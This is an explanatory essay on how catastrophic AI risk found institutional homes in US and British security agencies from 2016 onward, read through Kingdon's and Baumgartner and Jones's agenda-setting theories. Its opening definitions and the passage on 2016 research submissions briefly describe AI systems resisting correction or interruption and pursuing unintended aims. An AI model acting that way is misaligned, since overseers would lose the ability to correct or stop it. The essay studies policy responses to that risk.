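# How catastrophic AI risk found a bureaucratic home in national security agencies

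## Two theories of how an issue reaches a government agency

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. The harm could come from misuse, in which a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause it, for instance by designing a pathogen. It could also come from an accident, in which a system fails in a critical setting such as an air-defence network, or from loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it in time.

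From about 2016, people who took catastrophic AI risk seriously looked for a part of government that would be responsible for it. In the United States, and in a different form in Britain, most of the offices that took it up had a security mandate, meaning that their legal duties and powers concerned weapons, exports or cyber defence. Why those offices took it up and others didn't is largely a question of how agencies acquire new work, which political scientists have studied since the 1980s.

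### An issue without an owner

Governments mostly divide their work by substance, sector or adversary. One agency licenses reactors, another approves drugs, and another watches a foreign army. A general-purpose AI model fits none of these divisions, because the same model drafts contracts, tutors children and explains chemistry. Misuse was the easiest part of the risk to assign, since offices that guard against biological weapons and hackers already existed. Accidents fell partly to the regulators of aviation, medicine and other sectors, each responsible for AI only within its own field. No agency had ever been responsible for loss of control, in which a machine resists correction.

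There was also no disaster to force government to act, and no yearly count of victims for an office to report. Private companies built the systems, and Schiff (2023) suggests in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that sector agencies tended to interpret the social questions about AI through the norms and instruments they already had.

*Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) uses "ambiguity" for a state in which people can think about the same circumstances in many ways. More information reduces uncertainty but not ambiguity. The paper's example is the COVID-19 crisis, which was an issue of public health, civil rights, economic policy and globalisation. An AI model that can coach a novice through growing a virus is similarly a matter for health officials, police, export licensing and product safety. Testing the model more thoroughly will show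 how good the coaching is, but not which office should act.

### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that solutions in government often come before problems, the reverse of the usual picture. People in and around government develop proposals more or less independently of the problems of the day, then wait for a problem to attach them to. Kingdon called such a person a policy entrepreneur, meaning someone who invests time and reputation in joining a problem to a favoured solution.

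The theory, now called the multiple-streams framework, assumes that most policy-makers do not know early on which policy they want. It also assumes that they have almost no time for any single issue, come and go while a decision is under way, and do not understand the whole process. Under those conditions, a persistent person with a prepared proposal can have a good deal of influence, even if the proposal is unwise. Herweg and colleagues point out that this person may have stumbled on the proposal or may be pushing it to advance their career.

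Kingdon pictured three streams running through the political system, each on its own course.

The problem stream consists of conditions that people might come to regard as problems. A worsening indicator, a severe accident or bad news about an existing programme can draw attention to a condition, but someone still has to persuade policy-makers that it calls for action. Later scholars call that person a problem broker, who may also be the policy entrepreneur promoting a solution.

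In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise and recombine ideas over a long period of "softening up". The ideas most likely to survive are technically feasible and affordable, match the specialists' values, and have a fair chance of winning a political majority. These tests favour some responses to AI risk over others. The government already has the statute and application process it needs to license exports of computer chips. A duty to prevent loss of control is much harder to adopt. In 2016 it would have failed on feasibility alone, because there was no agreed technical method for it.

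The political stream consists of the government of the day, the legislature, parties, interest groups and the "national mood", Kingdon's term for what politicians believe the public thinks.

An issue can reach the agenda only if policy-makers see a problem that deserves attention and a workable proposal exists. In Herweg and colleagues' version, at least one elected leader must also back the proposal and be willing to gather a majority for it. Even then, these elements are likely to come together only during a policy window, a short period that opens when a crisis or a sharply worse indicator makes a problem pressing, or when a new government or a shift of mood changes the politics. Work on proposals does not open a window, so on this account good reports on AI risk would not have been enough.

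Kingdon's example, as a Wilson Center paper retells it, is energy. Interest was high after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, had faded by the time President Carter was trying to sell an energy programme, and returned in the spring of 1979, when the loss of Iranian oil produced long queues at petrol stations. America's dependence on imported oil presumably changed much less over those six years than attention to it did.

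Kingdon wrote about Congress and the presidency, so his framework needs some adjustment to fit an agency. An agency's political stream is narrower, consisting of the head of the agency, the White House, and the committees that control its budget. Much of the work may also be secret. Herweg and colleagues, adapting the theory to autocracies, argue that problem brokers who cannot reach a leader through public debate will work through the leader's circle or the bureaucracy. In the security agencies of democracies, classification shuts out public debate in much the same way, so one would expect the people who brought AI risk to these agencies to have been insiders, or outsiders with unusually good access.

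### Baumgartner and Jones on image and venue

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also American political scientists, asked instead why most policies hardly change from one year to the next while a few change abruptly. They called their theory punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts of rapid change.

In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) base their explanation on attention. A government faces thousands of issues, but its leaders can think about only a few. It therefore usually leaves each issue to a small community of specialists in the agencies, the legislature and the affected industries. These communities all work at the same time, out of public view. Bargaining within a community produces small adjustments. Large changes tend to come when an issue reaches the president and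 Congress, who take up one or a few at a time. Even then, reforms often fail at the point of decision.

When a single interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call the arrangement a policy monopoly. It needs an institution that is clearly responsible for the issue and a policy image, which is a shared understanding of the issue that mixes facts with emotional appeal. According to Cairney's (2011) textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, insiders protect the monopoly by presenting the problem as largely solved, dull, or too technical for outsiders, most of whom have neither the time nor the resources to object.

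People who lose inside a policy monopoly have reason to look elsewhere. Baumgartner and Jones use "venue" for any institution with authority to decide on an issue, and "venue shopping" for the search for a more receptive one. Few issues naturally belong to a single institution, so a court, a state government or another committee may accept a case that the responsible agency has refused. Cairney adds that the search is often trial and error.

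The core of the theory is that image and venue affect each other. When people begin to describe an issue in a new way, officials who had stayed out of it feel qualified to step in. They then discuss it in the terms of their own institution, which shifts the description further and draws in others. Each change makes the next more likely, a process Baumgartner and Jones call positive feedback. In negative feedback, pressure from one side meets counter-pressure from the other, and policy stays where it was. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* adds that this process also produces the institutions. A burst of attention may create a new office, which can then preserve the new image long after the public has lost interest.

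The statistical evidence comes from federal budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the yearly change, after inflation, in sixty categories of programme from fiscal year 1947 to 2003. Most changes were tiny. Compared with the bell curve that smooth adjustment to events would produce, moderate changes were scarcer and very large ones were far more common. According to Cairney, a bell curve would yield some 15 to 20 extreme values among roughly 3,300, but 75 of the changes were increases of more than 160 per cent. This is good evidence that governments change abruptly, but histories of single issues are needed to show whether a new image or a new venue caused any particular change.

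### The example of American nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power was the first full case in Baumgartner and Jones's 1993 book. Their proposal for the book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), lists the data they coded. They tracked press attention through the *New York Times* and the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles. They used the Congressional Information Service for activity in Congress and the *Encyclopedia of Associations* for the growth of interest groups. They also used stock indices, regulatory data and "reality checks", their term for figures on the underlying social or economic problem. They deliberately kept the analysis simple, charting the trends over time and looking at the order in which they changed.

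The monopoly began as a security arrangement. According to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stressed secrecy and weapons production, left no room for private commercial use, and gave the government a near-monopoly on the technology. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive jurisdiction over civilian and military nuclear matters. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes it as the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to legislate. When private companies later entered the field, an image of cheap power and technical progress supported them. Baumgartner and Jones write that Americans in 1955 expected electricity "too cheap to meter". Once that enthusiasm had produced a policy, the public turned to other matters and left the details to the Atomic Energy Commission,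 the industry and the joint committee.

By Cairney's account, the collapse began in the late 1960s, when environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists used public hearings on reactor licences to raise doubts about safety. Magazine and newspaper coverage grew, and during the 1970s negative articles began to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took an interest, most of them critical. Courts applied the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 to licences that the Atomic Energy Commission had already granted. State and local governments used planning law to delay construction. Congress abolished the joint committee by a law of 20 September 1977.

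The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania came after all of this, in March 1979. *Atomic Energy, 1945–1985*, in the Wilson Quarterly, observes that the American nuclear programme had stalled well before the accident. This famous shock therefore confirmed a change that was already far along.

Baumgartner and Jones say in their proposal that by the mid-1970s Americans were firmly convinced nuclear power was dangerous. But a poll cited by The Wilson Quarterly, taken just before the accident, found 53 per cent in favour of more nuclear plants and 29 per cent against. Opponents became a majority only afterwards. The press, the committees and the courts had turned against nuclear power earlier, so the image that mattered seems to have been the one held by people with access to a venue. Economics could also explain much of the story, since slower growth in demand for electricity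 and rising construction costs gave utilities their own reasons to stop ordering reactors. The theory therefore explains the end of the monopoly better than it explains all the cancelled plants.

### What each theory leads one to expect

If Kingdon is right, an entrepreneur moves first, with a solution that is older than the problem it ends up answering. For AI, this would mean looking for people who wanted chip controls or government testing of models before an event gave them their chance. Baumgartner and Jones focus on people who had failed in one venue, or expected to, and tried another. Officials may also seek out an issue themselves. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, expected ambitious committee chairs to hold hearings not tied to a bill to claim new issues and push rival committees to act. An agency can do something similar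 with a pilot project or a commissioned study.

Neither theory requires a catastrophe. Kingdon's requires a policy window, which an election can open as well as an accident can. In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, small events may accumulate until one of them sets off a large change. The two theories imply different timing. Kingdon's would fit if office after office took up the issue within months of a crisis or a change of government, while Baumgartner and Jones's would fit better if they took it up after a long accumulation with no obvious trigger.

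The theories also differ on what makes an office receptive. In Kingdon's theory, an office is receptive to proposals it could carry out with the tools, money and convictions it already has. In Baumgartner and Jones's, it is receptive to issues described in its own language. Nonproliferation officials, for example, should respond to AI risk when it is described as the spread of dangerous capability to hostile actors, which governments can counter by denying access. That description, the nonproliferation frame, is a policy image in the full sense. (Securitisation theory, from international relations, treats the act of naming something a security threat as the decisive step.) An office's tools and language have usually developed together, so it may be hard to tell which made it receptive, except in offices that had one without the other.

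Kingdon's framework would be weakened if an office took up AI risk with no crisis, new government or prepared proposal. The failure of a ready proposal while a window was open would be only weak evidence against it, because an open window makes coupling more likely but not certain. Baumgartner and Jones's theory would be weakened if the issue moved between venues while everyone kept describing it the same way, or if a new description spread widely but the issue stayed in the same venues. Steady yearly growth in staff and budgets would also be evidence against their theory.

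Both theories are easy to fit to a known outcome, because a historian can nearly always find a window shortly before a reform, or a change of language shortly before a change of venue. Checking the order of events helps guard against this, as does examining offices that had every apparent reason to take up the issue but declined. The two theories are also compatible. Baumgartner and colleagues use Kingdon's idea of a window to describe federal crime policy in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which of the three trends was the primary cause.

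### When an office counts as a home

Attention is cheap. Comparative research that Cairney reviews found that legislative committees turn to new issues far more easily than large governments move their budgets. A speech, a hearing or a strategy document on AI risk can therefore leave nothing behind. A bureaucratic home is something more demanding, and an office has to meet five conditions to qualify as one in full:

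1. A law, an executive order, a regulation or a formal delegation makes the issue part of the office's duty, so that ignoring it would be a failure to do the job.
2. The office has staff whose regular work is the issue, as opposed to people on loan or one enthusiast with other responsibilities.
3. It has money that it can expect to receive again next year.
4. It has some authority over others: to demand information, to refuse a licence, to order a change. The power to give advice is the weakest form of this, and access that a company may withdraw at will is not much stronger.
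5. The arrangement survives a change of government. In the United States the relevant dates are January 2017, January 2021 and January 2025, and in Britain July 2024. An office that acquired its powers in 2026 has yet to face this test.

An office can meet some of these and miss others, and knowing which ones it misses is often more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. The Atomic Energy Commission met all five. It had a statutory duty, a large staff and budget, and sweeping control over a technology, and it outlasted three changes of party in the White House. Congress still broke it up in 1974, so meeting all five does not make an office permanent.

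Several kinds of office took up catastrophic AI risk or had the chance to. White House science advisers, a commission that Congress set up to study AI and national security, and a network that placed specialists in government posts took it up early, between 2016 and 2022. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which works to keep weapons out of hostile hands, paid for an outside report on the risk. Offices responsible for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction had the classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon was dangerous. The American and British AI safety institutes were new bodies founded to test advanced models, and both later turned towards security. The National Security Agency and the Treasury became involved in 2026, after the company Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computers. The agency gathers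 signals intelligence and protects classified government networks, and the Treasury looks after the financial system. The Commerce Department's export-control office could refuse licences to export goods and technology, and it used that power on AI chips before anyone tried it on the models themselves.

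## Science offices, a defence commission and a staffing network, 2016–2022

The US government first treated catastrophic AI risk as a question for scientists. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on research, announced a series of public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. It also invited written comments and received 161. An interagency subcommittee drew on the workshops and comments for the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 12 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election.

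### The White House report of 2016

The council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, wrote about a page on the long-term risk. It defined "general AI" as a future system that could match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and agreed with what it took to be the expert consensus in industry that such a system was at least decades away. It described how machines might improve themselves until people could no longer understand or control them, with human extinction as the worst result. It concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

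The council reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. By this reasoning, an office responsible for preventing loss of control would have had no separate work to do.

The argument holds only if measures for a far more capable system can wait until that system is close, and if somebody is watching for it. It also depends on the estimate of "decades", which the council's own evidence supported rather loosely. One footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries from now. The main text cited a survey in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Another footnote cited a review which found that technology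 forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips.

Three of the council's 23 recommendations dealt with monitoring AI: the subcommittee should track progress and report to senior officials, the government should follow AI in other countries, and industry should keep the government informed. Researchers at the workshops had suggested milestones to look for, including a single method that could do jobs that had previously needed several. By about 2021 one kind of language model could translate, summarise and write computer code, which comes close to that milestone.

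Most of the other recommendations covered topics such as open data, self-driving vehicles, air traffic control, the workforce and autonomous weapons. One called on professionals and their societies to develop a mature field of AI safety engineering. No agency received a new duty, budget or power over developers because of general AI. The subcommittee had a charter and the job of monitoring developments, and its members came from other offices.

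Twenty departments and agencies were members, among them State, Energy, Commerce, the Treasury and the National Security Agency. All of these became involved in advanced AI and its dangers over the following decade. They had heard about the issue in 2016 but had no particular reason to act on it, so ignorance was probably not the main obstacle to acting sooner.

People who worked on AI risk were still pleased. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control, called the outcome "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The council had recommended research, which was largely what they had asked for. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had proposed four research topics, including how to remove an algorithm's incentive to resist interruption. Andrew Critch of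 MIRI had wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where engineers spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Neither excerpt from these submissions proposes a licence, a test before release, or an office that could require either. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream contained a research programme but no proposal yet that an agency could administer.

Some people who dismissed or postponed concern about losing control of AI already took its misuse seriously. In the comments that MIRI excerpted, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, but that people could do harm with AI through error or malice, and that this needed scrutiny. President Obama drew a similar distinction in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show general AI approaching, perhaps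 over decades, but he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) made the opposite complaint in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The council had noted that many people compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard suspected that its staff knew this was an understatement and chose it to avoid alarming the public.

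### What federal agencies treated as a problem

The 2016 report was one of 63 documents in Schiff's content analysis. Schiff started with 66 "key strategic documents" from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had posted on its AI website, then dropped a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. Schiff read the remaining 2,300 or so pages and labelled more than 4,100 relevant paragraphs. The labels covered 16 policy problems, 16 solutions, three issue frames, and the events and statistics that writers cited as reasons to act. Schiff based the initial list of labels on earlier research and revised it during the analysis. Schiff gave every document equal weight when calculating shares, so that one long document about bias, for example, would not distort the results.

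Innovation and ethics each appeared in nearly every document, but they differed greatly in how often they were the frame a document used most.

| Frame | Documents that mention it | Documents in which it is the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

In the other seven documents, no single frame was most common. Schiff found that ethical language was concentrated in introductions and mission statements and was sparser in passages about specific measures. Agencies often presented ethics as a means to another end, such as winning public trust to speed up adoption.

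The most common policy "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. The four most common categories made up 44 per cent of all mentions of problems, while five that Schiff grouped as social and ethical (bias, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values) together made up about 16 per cent.

Schiff's list of 16 problems leaves out artificial general intelligence because it includes only those that came up more than once per document on average. Monopoly and misinformation also fell below that threshold. "Misuse and hostile actors" and "security and military" both made the list, and 54 of the 63 documents mentioned a security or military problem. General AI by name was a marginal subject in federal strategy for five years, although some worries about loss of control may have been counted under "safety" or "value alignment", and Schiff generally left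 out footnotes and appendices.

Kingdon's problem stream suggests why. General AI had caused no accidents and changed no statistics. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about it, but Schiff found their warnings almost absent from the documents. About 96 per cent of the events that agencies cited, and 84 per cent of the statistics, concerned such things as technical advances, the economy, expert opinion and foreign rivals. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, a disaster or a protest. Agencies paid little attention even to actual wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes, so a hypothetical catastrophe had little chance of being noticed. The milestones that the White House council wanted to track might have provided the kind of statistic that agencies cited, but general AI came up too rarely for that to have happened.

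Finding workable solutions was also difficult. In 2019 the Commerce Department reported broad agreement that AI standards had to account for social and ethical issues, but said it was unclear how to do this or whether the science was ready. Schiff reads this as a failure to meet Kingdon's criterion of technical feasibility.

Schiff found that defence, homeland security and intelligence offices were unusually active in writing about the ethics of AI, which fits the later history of the issue fairly well. The Air Force warned that AI was not the answer to every problem. These agencies expected to use AI where a failure could kill people, so they had a practical reason to think about how it might fail.

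The study is limited because Schiff was the only coder, the government chose which documents to post, and the sample excluded hearings, private meetings and lobbying. It is good evidence of what agencies were prepared to publish, but much weaker evidence of what officials discussed among themselves, especially in the intelligence agencies.

### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress gave AI a second venue, in defence. Section 1051 of that year's defence authorisation act set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The chair of a later hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives introduced it as "a commission created by this committee". Talbert and colleagues expected ambitious committees to claim new issues in this way. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners.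 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission.

The law required NSCAI's commissioners to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence. According to the summary in the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, they were to consider competitiveness, technological advantage, research investment, the workforce, data, the "potential risks of military use", ethical concerns and the future evolution of AI. The last of these allowed them to discuss general AI if they wanted to.

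NSCAI's commissioners framed AI as a competition with China. According to the commission's *First Quarter Recommendations*, their interim report of November 2019 made global leadership in AI a national security priority. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) devoted half of its 16 chapters to "Winning the Technology Competition" and warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commissioners complained that a computer's defeat of a human champion at the board game Go had shocked other countries into action, but not the United States. According to VentureBeat, they described $40 billion for AI research as a "modest down payment".

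This emphasis was new. Geopolitics had been the leading frame in only four of Schiff's 63 documents. It is hard to say how much of the change the commission caused, because relations with China were getting worse anyway and Congress had asked for a study of competitiveness before the commissioners first met.

The commission came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when it wrote about hostile actors. In its draft, the NSCAI predicted "large-scale proliferation of AI-enabled capabilities", since many uses would need only modest resources and "good, but not great, expertise". It considered reckless use by rogue states, criminals and terrorists increasingly likely. It was recognisably treating AI as a nonproliferation problem, two years before most officials had heard of ChatGPT. However, its examples were fairly modest: faked videos, malware that rewrites itself, and cheap armed drones.

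The commissioners discussed accidents mainly in connection with war. They acknowledged that some AI systems were narrow and brittle, called for rigorous testing, and warned that badly designed autonomous weapons could make a conflict escalate. They also directly addressed one way AI could contribute to mass death, urging the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

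Loss of control received much less attention. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the part of NSCAI's final report that explains the technology, lists more general AI last among five research frontiers and emphasizes how far existing systems fall short of human abilities. The commissioners worried mainly that the United States would have too little AI. They argued in the draft that delay would leave the next generation with outdated tools against a modern adversary, so they were unlikely to recommend slowing AI development at home.

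The commission fell well short as a bureaucratic home. It could only advise, it closed in October 2021, and, according to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, it borrowed staff from government departments. It was much better at supplying proposals. The commissioners began issuing recommendations in 2019, before their final report, and attached draft laws and executive orders so that others could adopt them quickly. According to NSCAI, Congress put a number of the recommendations into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. Congress passes such an act every year, so defence proposals have a regular opportunity to become law that few other subjects have. The commission also recommended tighter controls on China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment, more than a year before the chip controls of October 2022.

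Baumgartner and Jones would expect people who failed at the science office to look for a friendlier venue. The record only partly supports this. The issue did move to a defence venue and its description changed, but Congress created the commission for its own reasons, and people who cared about catastrophic risk seem to have joined it afterwards.

### Building a supply of people

Jason Matheny is the clearest example of such a person. He published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, and from 2015 to 2018 he directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. While there, he co-led the research and development plan that the White House released alongside its 2016 report. He later served on the National Security Commission on AI.

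In January 2019 Matheny became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its main initial funder was Open Philanthropy, which gave $55 million over five years. This grant-maker, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It had made catastrophic AI risk one of its priorities, but most of CSET's early research was on more familiar security questions that already interested government offices, such as China's AI industry, the international market for technical talent, and semiconductors. This work gave CSET's researchers credibility in security circles that a paper on human extinction probably would not have.

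When the Biden administration took office in 2021, Matheny moved to the White House, where he held senior posts in technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan also went there from CSET, and some of this group later worked on the October 2022 chip controls. Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon.

This looks much like Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, and it fits the expectation that security agencies would hear about AI risk from insiders. But a career path shows only that someone had access. Members of this group plausibly also linked a proposal to a problem in the case of chips, while no comparable proposal for loss of control had reached an agency by 2022.

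Some advocates had started to study Kingdon themselves. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) observed that researchers on AI risk had written much about which policies governments should adopt but very little about how governments adopt them. Perry was an independent researcher in Berkeley, and Uuk worked for Effective Altruism Estonia. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has supplied much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. Perry and Uuk proposed a new subfield, "AI policymaking strategy", with the multiple-streams framework as one of its starting points.

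They advised advocates to list measurable indicators that politicians would care about, such as the spread of autonomous weapons, and to plan the order in which to pursue policies, perhaps beginning with something cheap like an advisory body that would make later steps easier. Advocates should also expect the political fight to depend on the kind of policy, since a basic income would divide the whole country while safety standards would mostly interest regulators, experts and companies.

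Perry and Uuk also recognized that the way a problem is framed affects the response to it. Officials who regard disabled people's access to buses as a transport problem may buy some special vans, but if they regard it as a civil rights problem, they have to rebuild the buses. Likewise, a description of AI risk that gets an agency interested will also narrow what the agency is prepared to do. They noted earlier advice that AI researchers should try to counteract the harm done by describing AI development as an arms race. The commission was adopting a similar description in the same year.

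Seven years later, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm drew a similar lesson from Kingdon for advocates who expect an AI crisis, arguing that laws passed after a shock consist largely of proposals written beforehand. One example is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a congressional commission that published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack of government networks came to light in 2020. gabsherm says governments carried out roughly 80 per cent of them over the next five years. The essay's examples are all successes, so they cannot show how often well-prepared proposals fail. gabsherm admits that they all also depended on relationships inside government, which outside advocates would have to build.

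If AI policy advocates behave like policy entrepreneurs because they have read about policy entrepreneurs, their behaviour is somewhat weaker evidence that Kingdon's theory describes politics in general, though whether they succeed is still informative.

The staffing effort became more systematic in 2022, when Remco Zwetsloot, a former CSET researcher, co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon selects people with expertise in AI, biosecurity and related fields and pays for them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This allowed an agency or senator's office to take on an AI specialist even if it had no budget for one. Open Philanthropy was an early funder.

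By 2026 the shortage had become acute in the security agencies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government* announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in the same month as a new executive order on AI and security, with placements to begin as soon as possible. It noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which the order gave several new tasks, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. A companion presidential memorandum directed the government's personnel office to create its own vetted reserve of outside AI experts. Horizon could react within weeks because it had spent four years building a recruitment system. In Kingdon's terms, the people it could recruit were a ready solution.

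### The dispute over donor-funded staff

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, many of them through Horizon. Critics in the article feared that these fellows would steer Congress towards speculative long-term dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also saw a commercial interest, since Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Rules aimed at distant catastrophes, such as licences for the most advanced models, might suit leading companies better than rules on their existing products.

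Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected the charge, saying that Horizon was independent of its funder and did not require fellows to hold or promote any particular view. The offices that host fellows choose whether to take them. Defenders could also point to the precedent of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 because legislators are often short of technical advice.

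The Daily Beast published a harsher attack in March 2024, the same week that the consultancy Gladstone AI released a report on AI risk paid for by the State Department. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described a web of effective altruists with growing influence on American AI policy. It singled out RAND, which under Matheny had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy and helped to shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It also reported that Democrats and Republicans had demanded more transparency about the links between effective altruism, RAND and the new AI Safety Institute.

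The Daily Beast article is a poor source on what these people believed. It describes their main fear as AI becoming conscious, although the usual argument about loss of control does not depend on consciousness, and it infers one person's views partly from his presence on an internet forum. It is more reliable on money and jobs. A single donor had helped fund a think tank, a fellowship programme and part of RAND's work, and people moved between these organisations and the White House. A senator who asked all of them for advice might have thought he was hearing several independent opinions.

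The replies from Horizon and its funder do not fully address this concern, because a programme can let its fellows say what they like and still affect policy through selection. People who apply for an AI fellowship probably worry about AI more than the average congressional aide does. Measuring the effect would require comparing offices that took fellows with similar offices that did not, and adjusting for the greater likelihood that offices already interested in AI would ask for a fellow. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes the effect harder to isolate, since it made AI a pressing subject in Washington at about the time the first Horizon fellows were arriving.

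Schiff's figures are a partial test of the claim that catastrophic risk crowded out present harms. Up to 2020, agency documents focused mainly on the promise of innovation. They gave fairly little space to discrimination and inequality, and even less to general AI. Present harms therefore received little official attention even before the fellowships existed. The critics could still be right about the period after 2022, which the study does not cover.

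## The State Department's nonproliferation bureau and the Gladstone report, 2021–2024

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gives government employees technical briefings on AI, raised catastrophic AI risk with officials in Washington without money from Open Philanthropy. Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded it with Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department. The brothers had started an earlier AI company in 2016, and they told VentureBeat that they decided to leave it after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 convinced them that models would keep improving as developers made them larger, and that developers had already made much progress in doing so.

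### The search for a responsible office

The brothers began briefing officials in 2021. Jeremie Harris recalls in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that their audiences ranged from working-level staff to cabinet secretaries. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials at the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, where they found a team that saw the issue as its job. Harris told GZERO Media that they "happened upon" this team, which sounds more like the trial and error Cairney describes than a planned campaign.

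What is known of this search comes largely from the founders. Public records show that the bureau later paid for a study, and a State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned it. But the founders did not name the offices that sent them elsewhere, and the department did not answer TIME's requests for comment. Gladstone's business was briefing the government, so it had an interest in saying that officials saw the danger but had nobody to handle it. Some of those officials may also have been politely turning the founders away. The account is still plausible, since none of the agencies on the White House's 2016 AI subcommittee had taken on the issue either.

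### The bureau's mandate and its call for proposals

The bureau worked to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and the technology behind them. TIME reports that some of its teams had an inter-agency mandate to address risks from emerging technologies. They already covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Extending this work to AI was fairly easy because the bureau needed no new law, only a reason to think that AI could help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction or could do comparable damage.

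The money came from the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which operates under a 1992 law that Congress passed to help the former Soviet republics. *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, a later U.S. State Department call for proposals, describes the fund's field as weapons of mass destruction, destabilising conventional weapons "and related technologies", and its role as filling urgent gaps "that no other [US government] entity can fulfill". If the Harrises' account of their search is right, catastrophic AI risk was one of those gaps.

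On 26 October 2022 the fund invited American organisations to compete for a single award of up to $250,000. According to HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), the fund wanted an assessment of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, particularly during research and development. It asked applicants to cover intentional and accidental harm, "including misalignment", meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment is the usual explanation of how people might lose control of AI. The bureau wanted the study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored.

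Applications closed on 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bureau had invited them before ChatGPT made AI a public issue. The date of the award is less clear. TIME cites public records that put it in November 2022, which would mean that the bureau chose a winner within two days of the deadline. Gladstone says it worked on the plan for thirteen months, which, counting back from the plan's completion date, implies a start in late January 2023. Either way, most of the work took place after ChatGPT's release.

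This sequence fits Kingdon's framework rather poorly. There had been no disaster, the Biden administration was nearly two years old, and the bureau was paying someone to suggest a solution because it didn't have one ready. The Commerce Department had announced its first broad controls on AI chips earlier the same month, which may have made AI more familiar to nonproliferation officials. But $250,000 is a small sum for a federal department, and an office can commission a study without waiting for a policy window.

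Jeremie Harris and Beall had briefed the bureau before it issued the call, and their company then won the competition. That may be ordinary in government contracting, but it meant that the people assessing whether AI belonged on the bureau's list had already been urging the government to act on AI.

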